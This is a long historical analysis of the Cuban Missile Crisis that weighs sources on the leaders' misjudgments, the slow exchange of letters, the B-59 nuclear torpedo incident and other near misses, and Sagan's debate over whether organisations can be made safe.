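Several of the beliefs in the table below come from later accounts. *Managing the Next Great Power Crisis* (DeLanzo, 2017) gives the CIA's troop estimate. In *The Nation*, scholars who worked with McNamara and Castro describe Castro's view. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser (2025) argues that each leader had trouble controlling his own forces but believed the other had no such trouble.

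| Belief | Who held it | What was true | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba held about 10,000 Soviet troops | The CIA | About 43,000 Soviet personnel were there | DeLanzo; Morgan |
| Soviet short-range weapons in Cuba had no nuclear warheads | American invasion planners | About 100 of the roughly 160 warheads in Cuba were tactical | Morgan; Kristensen and Norris |
| Moscow did not base nuclear missiles abroad | The CIA, in a September estimate | It had put some in East Germany for six months in 1959 | Morgan |
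| Khrushchev mainly wanted leverage over Berlin | Kennedy and most of his advisers | Defending Cuba and narrowing the missile gap were probably his main motives | Bernstein; Morgan |
| Kennedy would put up with missiles in Cuba, as Khrushchev had with those in Turkey | Khrushchev | Kennedy decided within hours that they had to go | Morgan |
| The White House had already decided to destroy the Cuban revolution | Castro | It had made no such decision before it found the missiles | The Nation |
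| The other leader had firm control of his forces | Kennedy and Khrushchev | Officers on both sides took dangerous steps without orders | Glaeser; Bernstein |

Khrushchev could have corrected his mistake about Kennedy. According to Morgan, Gromyko told him that nuclear missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States. Oleg Troyanovsky, an assistant who had grown up in America, also expected a hostile reaction, but Khrushchev did not ask him.

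Kennedy misjudged Khrushchev in return. Kennedy meant his warning of 4 September to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba, but Khrushchev, who heard about it three days later at his villa on the Black Sea, added more tactical nuclear warheads to the shipment.

### The invasion the United States was preparing

On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended an air attack, followed by an invasion seven days later. McNamara recalled that the air force planned 1,080 sorties for the first day. According to Welch and Blight, the military had rushed some 100,000 troops and more than 500 combat aircraft to Florida, including a third of the air force's tactical fighters worldwide.

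Most American officers thought that conventional forces could probably defeat the Soviet troops in Cuba, Norris writes. McNamara said in Moscow in 2001 that he and Kennedy had forbidden the invasion force to bring tactical nuclear launchers, and he denied that the Americans had known about Soviet tactical launchers on the island (Carnegie Endowment, *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War*, 2001). His denial was wrong, because on 26 October McCone had shown Kennedy a photograph of a Luna, a short-range Soviet rocket, and pointed out that it might mean the Soviet troops had tactical nuclear weapons. Morgan found no sign that anybody followed this up.

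The landing force would have met four Soviet mechanised infantry regiments and the Cuban army. By Morgan's count, the Soviets had 80 nuclear warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for the Lunas, six for other coastal missiles and six bombs for the IL-28 aircraft. The cruise missile warheads had yields of 2 to 20 kilotons. Three of the cruise missiles were near the Guantánamo naval base, where 5,000 marines were stationed, and each had a warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The air strikes would probably have missed the stored warheads. Thirty years later, General Nikolai Beloborodov, who had been in charge of the warheads, met American participants who still wanted to know where he had kept them.

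A nuclear war would have required several further steps, none of them certain. Kennedy would have had to order the invasion, and someone on the Soviet side would then have had to fire a nuclear weapon. Morgan writes that Kennedy intended to invade if Khrushchev did not settle, but if Rusk's memory is right, Kennedy was also keeping a public trade of missiles in reserve.

Historians disagree most about this second step. After 22 October, Pliyev's orders barred him from using nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. Radchenko explains in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the argument that Pliyev had permission earlier depends on an unsigned, unsent draft of 8 September. Even if Pliyev did have permission, Radchenko adds, it would take an imaginative leap to conclude that he would have used the weapons.

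Other witnesses had no such doubts. Nikolai Leonov, who ran the KGB's Cuban department for many years, found it inconceivable that the Soviet commander would have left his tactical weapons unused. Beloborodov put the odds in conventional forces at ten to one against the Soviets, and thought that only tactical nuclear weapons could have stopped a massive assault. Soviet officers could also have fired some of the weapons without authority, because the cruise missile warheads had no locks. Morgan writes that a lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched a missile.

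Morgan compares this danger to the loss of Major Anderson's plane, which officers in Cuba shot down against Moscow's wishes because they thought an invasion was near. Shooting down one plane is weak evidence of whether an officer would start a nuclear war. But an invasion would have put many officers in that position at once, some of them losing and perhaps cut off from headquarters. Khrushchev would also have come under pressure to lift the ban himself. McNamara's claim that the invaders would "almost surely" have met nuclear fire is stronger than this evidence allows, but the chance was serious enough that nobody who knew about the warheads could have called the invasion a conventional operation.

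Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond to the deaths of thousands of American troops. Morgan thinks Kennedy would very likely have used nuclear weapons against targets in Cuba. He considers a full nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union less likely, though possible.

### What McNamara and Castro learned in Havana

When General Gribkov mentioned the tactical warheads at the Havana conference in January 1992, McNamara turned pale and asked the interpreters to confirm the translation, as people sitting next to him recalled in The Nation. He then asked Castro whether he had known about the warheads, whether he would have recommended using them, and what would have happened to Cuba. Castro replied that he would have agreed to their use. He had assumed that any invasion would lead to nuclear war and that Cuba would disappear.

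In a private meeting after the conference, Castro asked whether the United States would have invaded if he had refused the missiles. McNamara paused for a long time and said no, but added that he could understand why Castro had thought it would. If McNamara was right, an invasion was unlikely until Castro accepted the missiles to prevent one.

McNamara had a reputation to protect, but some evidence from 1962 supports his answer. Notes printed alongside his 2002 article record him telling the Chiefs on 15 October, the day before Kennedy learned of the missiles, that the president wanted no military action in the next three months. He added that Kennedy could not be sure of this because the president did not control events. But a report prepared for the Chiefs that March had suggested ways to create a pretext for an invasion, including a fake attack on Guantánamo by friendly Cubans in uniform.

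Castro seems to have mistaken such plans for a decision to carry them out. By the time he wrote to Khrushchev on 26 October, though, he was close to the truth. The next day the Joint Chiefs recommended the attack he was expecting.

### The two letters

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). Somebody had to translate each letter, encode it, send it by telegraph or radio and decode it at the other end. *High-Stakes Hotline*, a local newspaper account from 27east, reports that an official message typically took six hours.

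Khrushchev's letter of Friday, 26 October, took almost twice as long. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy's telegram with the translation is marked 7 p.m. According to a State Department note in Khrushchev (1962), *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, it reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, eleven and a half hours after the messenger had handed over the letter.

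The letter was also vague. Its full text, in the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), contains no explicit offer to remove the missiles. Khrushchev offered to ship no more weapons to Cuba and added only that Soviet specialists would not be needed there if the United States pledged not to invade. That same day Alexander Fomin, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, gave the television reporter John Scali a clearer version, in which the Soviet Union would withdraw its offensive weapons. The ExComm interpreted the two messages together.

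Khrushchev also assured Kennedy that the ships then heading for Cuba had no weapons aboard. This was probably true, because he had turned the missile ships around, but Kennedy had little reason to believe it. A few days earlier Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that the president felt deliberately deceived.

On Saturday morning Kennedy learned from a news ticker of the second letter, with its demand about the Jupiters, and read the report aloud to the ExComm. He asked whether that demand had been clear in the first letter, and someone said no. McNamara asked how they could negotiate with somebody who "changes his deal before we even get a chance to reply." Bundy thought somebody in Moscow must have overruled Khrushchev. These remarks appear in Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962*.

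Bundy's guess lasted for decades. In 1987 Welch and Blight still described the second letter as apparently the work of a committee, but historians now agree that Khrushchev wrote both. According to Morgan, soon after sending the first letter Khrushchev read a translation of a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, which suggested swapping the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, and decided that he could get more. Some people have wondered whether the administration prompted Lippmann to suggest the swap, but nobody has proved this.

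The ExComm therefore wrongly imagined that the Soviet leaders were divided. Nobody could explain why the Soviets had shot down Anderson's plane just as Khrushchev was offering a deal.

Khrushchev broadcast his new demand, and Kennedy complained that this had caused "maximum tension and embarrassment" because the Turks were bound to reject a public trade. If the proposal had been private, Kennedy could have talked to them first.

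Bundy suggested telling Khrushchev that Washington preferred his proposals from the night before. Kennedy's formal reply did so and accepted a more definite offer than Khrushchev had put in writing. Officials later called this the "Trollope Ploy," after heroines in Anthony Trollope's novels who treat an ambiguous gesture as a marriage proposal. The reply went out at 8:05 p.m. on Saturday, and the Americans also gave the text to the Soviet embassy and released it to the press, according to the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962).

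On Sunday Khrushchev accepted over Moscow radio, and the news reached Washington at nine in the morning. Kennedy answered that afternoon, writing that he was replying at once although he had not yet received the official text (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

By the end, both leaders were relying on the press and radio because these were faster than their own diplomats. But the promise about the Jupiters was secret, so Dobrynin had to send it to Moscow in a coded telegram. This may be why the Presidium's notes mention the promise only after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

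Castro's letter took even longer to arrive. According to Morgan, the Soviet ambassador's advance warning of it reached Moscow at 2 p.m. on Saturday, and the full text arrived at 1 p.m. on Sunday. By then, Khrushchev had probably told the Presidium that he would dismantle the missiles.

### The hotline of 1963

The Soviet Union had proposed better communication between heads of government in July 1962, three months before the crisis. It would not separate the proposal from its plan for general disarmament, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 12 December the United States took up the idea in a working paper for the disarmament conference in Geneva. The American diplomats wanted to reserve the link for emergencies but saw no need to list in advance what would count as one, according to a history posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

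The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hot Line Agreement on 20 June 1963. It created a telegraph link between the two governments, with one circuit by transatlantic cable and another by radio (Atomic Archive, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*). Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step."

With such a line, Kennedy could have had Khrushchev's first letter by about noon on Friday, even allowing two hours for translation. Moscow radio broadcast the second letter, which added the demand to remove the Jupiters, at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday. Kennedy would have had most of a day to accept the first offer before then, instead of less than thirteen hours, most of them overnight. They might have reached a settlement that didn't include the Jupiters, although Khrushchev could still have changed his mind. He could also have made the second demand privately.

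27east reports that White House advisers thought faster communications might have prevented the crisis, or at least shortened it. Faster communications could well have shortened it but probably wouldn't have prevented it, since Khrushchev had planned to hide the missiles until they were ready and could have lied just as easily over a hotline.

Gromyko deceived Kennedy face to face on 18 October, so there was no delay in communication. The Cold War International History Project notes that his report to Moscow the next day contains no hint that the Americans had found the missiles. Kennedy's September warning had also arrived promptly, but it backfired.

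A direct line between two leaders can reach a submarine captain or an anti-aircraft crew only if the leaders can reach their own forces. It can help when one government wants to tell the other that it is worried about what the other is doing. In the autumn of 2022, Radchenko writes, Washington thought that Russia might be preparing to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and sent the Kremlin both threats and reassurances. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Russia had meant to use one.

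### Which mistakes the ExComm could correct

Llewellyn Thompson corrected an important mistake on 27 October. Kennedy thought that Khrushchev could not retreat after publicly demanding the removal of the Jupiters, and that negotiation would probably not get the missiles out of Cuba. Thompson disagreed. He said the important thing for Khrushchev was being able to say "I saved Cuba; I stopped an invasion." Thompson thought the key to a settlement was the defence of Cuba, a motive the ExComm had neglected in the first week.

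McNamara writes that Thompson was exactly right that Khrushchev would settle for a pledge about Cuba alone. The outcome alone can't show this, because Kennedy also gave up the Jupiter missiles. The Presidium's notes are better evidence because they show that Khrushchev was ready to accept such a deal on 25 October. Thompson was one of the lowest-ranking people in the room, but he knew Khrushchev personally, and Kennedy questioned him directly when Thompson disagreed.

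The government failed to correct another mistake although it already had the information to do so. In January 1961 the CIA reported that Soviet missiles had been in East Germany two years earlier. The officials who wrote the September 1962 estimate had apparently not seen this report, and nobody mentioned it in the ExComm. Morgan thinks that knowing about it would have led to more flights over Cuba and an earlier discovery of the missiles there.

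More discussion could have made them allow for their ignorance, although it could not have established how many tactical warheads were in Cuba, who had written the second letter or whether Moscow had ordered the attack on Anderson's plane. On 21 October Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have led the air strike, whether he could destroy all the missiles. Sweeney said he could not rule out that one or two would survive, and McNamara felt at once that they would begin with the quarantine. Even after McCone's photograph, nobody asked the Chiefs what the landing force would do if one of those rockets carried a nuclear warhead.

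## Submarine B-59 and other events outside the leaders' control

The tactical weapons in Cuba would have mattered only if Kennedy had ordered an invasion, but at sea a nuclear weapon could have gone off on 27 October without a decision by either leader. American destroyers spent that Saturday afternoon trying to bring the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, and nobody in Washington knew it carried a nuclear torpedo.

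People often call this a near miss, an event that could have led to catastrophe had one or a few further conditions been different. The label is easy to misuse, because anyone can turn a mishap into a war by imagining enough further mishaps. Three things have to be shown:

- The event happened, preferably on the evidence of records made at the time or of witnesses who did not learn the story from each other.
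- The missing conditions were few, and each could easily have been present that day.
- The event had a plausible path to the catastrophe in question. A nuclear explosion at sea would have been terrible, but a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have taken further decisions.

### The submarine and its orders

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula, in the Soviet Arctic, on 1 October to open a base at Mariel in Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear, and a special officer to look after the nuclear one. Drent (2003), reviewing the first two books on the episode in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, writes that these were among the first Soviet submarines to go to sea with such weapons. He puts the warhead's yield at 15 kilotons, about that of the Hiroshima bomb. The historian Serhii Plokhy puts it at 10, in a passage reprinted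 in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021). He adds that the torpedo was meant to wreck ships with shock waves, and that a 20-kiloton American underwater test in 1946 raised waves up to 94 feet high.

Accounts conflict on when a captain could fire this torpedo. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen veteran submarine officers, wrote that captains could fire it only on a special order from the minister of defence. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, above or below the waterline. A page by American destroyer veterans, *Cuban Missile Crisis Comes to the Front*, lists three conditions that the captains were supposedly told to copy into their logs: depth bombs rupturing the hull, gunfire hitting the submarine on the surface, or an order from Moscow. The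 list closely resembles a scene in Peter Huchthausen's book *October Fury*, which Drent finds less credible than Mozgovoi's version because the dialogue is imagined.

Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the four-submarine brigade, was aboard B-59. In his only known public account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), he quoted the written battle instructions, which allowed a captain to use conventional weapons on orders from the head of the navy or if his submarine came under armed attack. The sentence he quoted did not mention nuclear weapons. None of these versions allowed a captain to fire the nuclear torpedo on his own authority at ships that had not damaged his submarine.

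### The signal that did not arrive

Moscow had ordered the submarines to cross the Atlantic at about twice the speed at which they could stay hidden. The submarines were not designed for warm water. Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50 degrees Celsius in the compartments and up to 65 around the diesels, with several times the normal level of carbon dioxide. According to Drent, each man got about a cup of fresh water a day. The diesels needed air, so the submarines had to come up regularly to recharge the batteries that drove them underwater. American aircraft made this harder every day. The US Navy tried to keep each submarine down until its batteries ran out, a method Arkhipov called "hunt to exhaustion."

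The Americans knew that a frightened submarine crew might start shooting. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), a collection of naval documents, McNamara told the navy on 23 October to signal to submarines and not attack them. A ship would drop four or five small explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them was to surface on an easterly course. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. McNamara explained it to the ExComm on the morning of the 24th, and Robert Kennedy thought the few minutes of that discussion worried his brother more than any others. The president asked whether they could avoid having the first exchange of fire with a Russian submarine.

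The captains later told the National Security Archive that they never received the procedure, but Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper, reports that B-59 received it before diving on 25 October. The captains' version is more likely. An American destroyer logged B-59 on an easterly course when it surfaced, which fits the newspaper's version, but east was also the way out from Cuba. Arkhipov also complained that the submarines had poor contact with headquarters and got most of their news from American public radio.

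Even a crew that knew the code would have had to distinguish a practice charge from a weak or distant real one. John Peterson, who served on the destroyer *Beale*, said at the 2002 conference in Havana that his shipmates had resented using charges that only made a bang. They put hand grenades inside toilet-roll tubes, which held down the safety levers until the cardboard fell apart, so the grenades exploded near the hull.

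### The afternoon and night of 27 October

The *Beale*'s *Deck Log Book* (U.S. Navy, 1962) gives the best timetable. At 3:50 p.m. the *Beale* and two other destroyers, the *Cony* and the *Murray*, left the aircraft carrier *Randolph* to investigate a contact. By 4:40 all three had it on sonar. At 4:59 the *Beale*'s crew dropped five hand grenades "as a challenge to submarine for identification," and at 5:10 they tried a sonar signal. By 5:33 every ship had made its challenge, and nobody had heard a reply.

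*Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes the same hours from inside B-59, where Orlov led the radio interception team. He compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were almost flat, only the emergency lights worked, and three duty officers fainted one after another. After about four hours, something stronger than the earlier charges went off. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had been unable to reach the general staff, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and said, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and to Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

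B-59 surfaced at 8:50 p.m., according to the *Beale*'s log, three hours and fifty-one minutes after the first grenades. Orlov's estimate of the interval, though given decades later, is close to this. If the destroyer kept Washington time, Robert Kennedy had met Dobrynin an hour earlier and the ExComm was about to reconvene.

Savitsky and Arkhipov climbed to the bridge on top of the conning tower and found American ships all around them. Arkhipov counted an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, more than 300 shells from aircraft cannon, and destroyers cutting across the bow. The first plane switched on its searchlights one to three seconds before it opened fire, blinding the men on the bridge. Savitsky could not understand what was happening or give orders. Once he could see again, it was clear the plane was firing past the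 submarine. The eleven overflights that followed worried the men less.

Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign on the *Cony*, remembered the scene differently in Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He asked the submarine by flashing light whether it needed help, and Savitsky said no. After a tense but quiet hour, a Neptune patrol plane flew over and dropped incendiary devices to light its photographs. B-59 turned until its forward torpedo tubes pointed at the *Cony*. Slaughter's captain told him to signal an apology, Savitsky acknowledged it, and the submarine turned back to the east. Later that night the *Cony* sent over bread and cigarettes by line.

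The *Beale*'s officers logged no gunfire. They logged aircraft making illuminated photographic runs from 8:52, two minutes after B-59 surfaced, which is hard to reconcile with Slaughter's account of a quiet hour. The *Beale*'s crew went to antisubmarine battle readiness at 9:48, about when Slaughter remembered the Neptune arriving. But they may only have been preparing for their own close photographic run at 10:00. Photographic flashes might explain much of what the Soviet sailors took for cannon fire. But Arkhipov said he could see where the shots were going, and officers on a destroyer had little reason to log what an aircraft fired.

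### What the witnesses said

| Witness | Where he was | When the danger came | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | In B-59, below | Underwater, after about four hours of charges | Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted two officers and surfaced |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge | After surfacing, and only as something that might have happened | Savitsky's sight returned and he saw that the plane was not hitting them |
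| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not aboard | After surfacing | A signals officer blocked the ladder, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, torpedo officer and navigator | In B-59, below | Twice, once underwater and once after surfacing | Savitsky changed his mind; then Arkhipov saw the American apology |
| Slaughter | On the *Cony* | After surfacing | The apology |

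The Soviet witnesses all describe a worn-out crew and a captain who thought, or might easily have thought, that he was under attack. All the witnesses who mentioned the torpedo, except Arkhipov, said that Savitsky called for it. According to Burr and Blanton, the other submarine captains did not believe in 2002 that he would have given such an order. But by 2012 one of those captains, Ketov, had told the historian Svetlana Savranskaya that Savitsky had given the order, which weakens the captains' objection.

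Orlov said the worst moment came underwater, while Ketov said it came on the bridge. Leonenko and Mikhailov, whose memories Plokhy used and Peace News summarises, remembered two orders, which would reconcile the accounts. They recalled that Savitsky agreed to surface after the first order and gave the second when the Neptune flew over. The second moment was probably more dangerous. Savitsky had only noises to judge by underwater, but on the surface he saw a destroyer in front of him and what looked like gunfire, and his written instructions allowed him to use at least his ordinary torpedoes against an armed attack.

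The witnesses also disagree about whether Savitsky's order to ready the nuclear torpedo got through. According to Ketov, whose account is in a National Security Archive review of the testimony (2022), Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and wanted the torpedo made ready, but the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Savitsky could not get down, so the order never reached the torpedo officer. In Leonenko's version, Savitsky was already below and had given his order when the signals officer got stuck on the ladder behind him with the searchlight. Arkhipov was still above, so he could read the apology and shout down to stop the preparations. Leonenko was responsible for the torpedo tubes and Ketov was on a different submarine, so Leonenko is the better witness on this point.

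Arkhipov's silence about an incident on B-59 is poor evidence that nothing happened, because he had reasons to say little. He was answering a 1995 newspaper article that he considered part of a plot to disgrace the Soviet armed forces, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting its headline. The captains' draft report from December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote himself, contains nothing about such an incident. But the captains were about to brief their superiors in Moscow and would hardly have volunteered the story.

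Memory is a further problem because most of these men spoke thirty to fifty years afterwards. Drent warns that both early books contain far-fetched material that reflects a Russian taste for tall stories. Slaughter repeats Savitsky's outburst almost word for word, but he was on another ship and must have learned of it later.

### Whether Arkhipov cast the deciding vote

In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo, and only Arkhipov refused. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) gives this version, saying that Maslennikov agreed to the launch and that Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent only because Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be on board.

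No log or testimony describes such a vote. Orlov, the source for most retellings, said only that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov before deciding to surface, not what either man advised. Arkhipov mentioned no vote, and Ketov and Leonenko described him calling out from the bridge when he saw what the Americans were doing. *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arms Control Wonk's review of Plokhy's book, says that the three officers had agreed to vote before using the torpedo, but adds that Plokhy does not confirm that they did. Savranskaya said in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm the order. A rule requiring agreement may therefore have existed, though it does not fit Mozgovoi's claim that only the defence minister could release the weapon.

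The story spread from the 2002 conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," as Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. Twenty years later, his organisation wrote more cautiously that Arkhipov had "helped" Savitsky avoid a possibly catastrophic decision. Several retellings also wrongly call Arkhipov the commander of all four submarines. He was the brigade's chief of staff, and another officer commanded it.

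The cautious version still gives Arkhipov an important part, one that did not require a veto. If Ketov or Leonenko is right, he stayed calm, realised that what his captain had taken for an attack was a signal, and acted within moments.

### How close B-59 came to using the torpedo

A nuclear explosion would have happened only if Savitsky persisted, the torpedo officer obeyed, anyone else whose consent the rules required gave it, and the weapon worked. The explosion would probably also have killed Savitsky's own crew, because the *Cony* was, by Slaughter's estimate, about 200 feet away. Nikolai Shumkov, captain of B-130, another of the four submarines, is supposed to have said he would never use his nuclear torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did."

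Shumkov's story comes from Huchthausen, so it needs some caution. While American destroyers were dropping charges on B-130, Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The security officer for the special weapon told him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. If the same rule applied on B-59, Savitsky's order would have met a similar obstacle. But nobody has shown that anything physically prevented B-59's crew from arming the weapon.

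Burr and Blanton doubt that disciplined officers would have fired deliberately, and consider an accident the greater risk. Orlov agreed, as did Joseph Bouchard, an American naval officer who wrote a major study of the navy's operations in the crisis. The fear was reasonable. Drent notes that a torpedo exploded inside a Soviet submarine in harbour earlier in 1962, killing 131 men, and Bouchard cited an American frigate that launched a torpedo by mistake in 1983. Preparing a nuclear torpedo in intense heat, with men fainting, would have increased the risk of an accident even if Savitsky never meant to fire.

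The American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board, and a retired admiral told Burr that the navy would have made a "nuclear counter-response" if the torpedo had exploded near the *Cony*. Kennedy would have learned that a Soviet nuclear weapon had destroyed American ships while the Chiefs were urging an attack on Cuba, and he could not have known that Moscow had not ordered it. He might still have held back. The evidence is good enough to call B-59 a near miss for a nuclear explosion at sea, but calling it a near miss for general war also requires predicting what Kennedy and Khrushchev would have done next.

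Other Soviet submarines posed similar risks. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that broken equipment and unreliable communications might have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. A fifth submarine, B-75, carried two nuclear torpedoes and had instructions to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapon if the Americans attacked them. Moscow recalled it after Kennedy announced the quarantine.

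### Two spy planes on the same day

The loss of Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba is much better documented. Two Soviet generals, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, ordered the plane shot down that morning. They could not reach Pliyev, their commander, and the plane was about to leave with photographs of Soviet positions. Malinovsky later told Pliyev that his men had been too hasty. Only Kennedy's decision to withhold a reprisal prevented an American attack on Soviet soldiers. This makes the shootdown the clearest near miss of the day, though the further steps to nuclear war were again uncertain.

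Captain Charles Maultsby had flown the other U-2 from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole, a routine way of detecting Soviet nuclear tests. His compass was of little use so close to the pole, and the northern lights hid the stars he needed to steer by, so he flew over the Soviet Far East by mistake. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because U.S. forces were on alert, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, apparently without the Joint Chiefs' knowledge. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska.

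The flight could have led to disaster if the two groups of fighters had met and an American pilot had used the only powerful weapon he had, or if Soviet commanders had mistaken the lone U-2 for the start of an attack. In his letter of 28 October, Khrushchev complained that an intruding American plane could easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber, though he was settling the crisis at the time and had an interest in sounding alarmed. Still, the flight took place on an especially dangerous day, and nobody in Washington had thought to cancel it.

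### A missile test and false warnings

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, collected many of the less famous incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One happened at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where the air force tested intercontinental missiles. When the alert began, crews put nuclear warheads on most of the missiles there and aimed them at the Soviet Union. One missile was still due for a test flight over the Pacific, and the base launched it on schedule early on 26 October. Nobody in Washington seems to have considered how the launch might look to Moscow.

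This case is weaker than the others because Soviet observers would have had to know about the warheads, detect the launch and mistake its direction. In 1962 the Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect a missile launch, so it would probably have learned of the test too late to react.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed a war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them. If the fighters had taken off, they might have met American bombers they did not expect,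 but nuclear war with the Soviet Union would still have been several steps away.

On Sunday morning, 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida, near Tampa. The air force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba that week. The operators had been running a training tape of an attack from the island when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The predicted moment of impact passed without an explosion, and minutes later Washington heard of Khrushchev's acceptance. The false alarm could have led to war only if an American leader had been willing to retaliate on the basis of one radar station's report, and nothing in the White House tapes suggests that Kennedy would have done so.

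The most dramatic of these stories may not be true. *The Okinawa missiles of October*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the account of John Bordne, a former air force missile crewman. He said that in the early hours of 28 October, his crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa received what seemed to be valid orders to launch nuclear cruise missiles, and that the senior officer at the site refused because the alert level was too low for a real attack. The Bulletin's editor presented the story as unconfirmed and asked readers for information. Other men who had served with the missiles on Okinawa later told *Stars and Stripes* that it never happened. No document has settled whether it did.

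### Sagan's argument and the reply to it

Sagan used such incidents to test two theories about dangerous technology. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control had argued that an organisation can become highly reliable, provided its leaders put safety first, add backups, train people to act correctly without waiting for orders, and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their managers do, because their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees and one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Sagan expected the American nuclear forces to support the first theory, since nobody had better reasons to be careful or more money to spend on safety. He found more close calls than he had expected, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

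On this view, a president who orders an alert changes thousands of routines at once and cannot check how they will combine. Arming the fighters in Alaska was a sensible precaution, and sampling the air near the pole was a sensible way to monitor Soviet tests, but together they nearly brought nuclear-armed American fighters into contact with Soviet ones. Safety measures can do harm in the same way. The navy dropped charges on submarines to avoid a battle with them, but the charges made Savitsky think the battle had begun. An extra radar that gives more warning of a real attack can also produce false warnings.

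Defenders of the system reply that the safeguards worked. The pilots in Alaska did not fire, the officer at Volk Field stopped the fighters, and the false warning from Moorestown went no further. On B-130, if the story is accurate, a security officer cited the rule and the captain accepted it. Burr and Blanton credit "cool heads, professionalism, and some amount of luck." Todd La Porte, one of the researchers Sagan criticised, objected that his group had described how a few unusual organisations stayed safe and had never promised that others would.

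This reply works best where a rule or a trained person did what the designers intended, as at Volk Field and perhaps on B-130. It works less well for B-59, because no planner counted on a signals officer getting stuck on a ladder, and the brigade's chief of staff could have sailed on one of the other three submarines. If a rule did require other officers to agree, it was a real safeguard, but none of the witnesses said that it stopped Savitsky. It is harder to tell from the good outcome how strong the system was, because weak safeguards can also hold by luck.

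Sagan also argued that organisations learn badly from close calls because the people involved have reasons to hide them, and the B-59 case strongly supports him. The Soviet captains left the incident out of their report and kept quiet for more than thirty years. The American crew swore an oath of secrecy without knowing about the nuclear torpedo. Both navies therefore finished the operation without the information that should have made them change how they hunted or armed submarines.

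## How much the outcome owed to deliberation and how much to luck

A peaceful ending makes the decisions before it look wise, whether or not they were. The case for copying the decisions of October 1962 has four steps:

1. Kennedy and his advisers deliberated well.
2. The crisis ended without war.
3. It ended without war because they deliberated well.
4. Leaders in other crises would do better if they deliberated in the same way.

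Bryan Groves, a U.S. Army strategist, emphasizes Kennedy's deliberation in The Strategy Bridge's *The Importance of Presidential Decision Making*. He praises Kennedy for thinking about long-term consequences, making his advisers keep revising their options, and managing rivalries inside his government. He argues that presidents did none of this well over the Bay of Pigs, Vietnam or the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Groves accepts that good deliberation does not guarantee a good result and that chance can produce one, but he thinks the odds of that are low.

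Groves picked his one success and three failures knowing how each had turned out, and this seems to affect what he counts as good practice. He approves of Kennedy's leaving Johnson, Taylor and McCone out of the final deliberations, while admitting that this is not normally healthy. If war had followed, leaving them out would probably be counted as a mistake. He also calls it "miraculous," and a credit to cool heads, that incidents such as the loss of the U-2 did not derail efforts to resolve the crisis.

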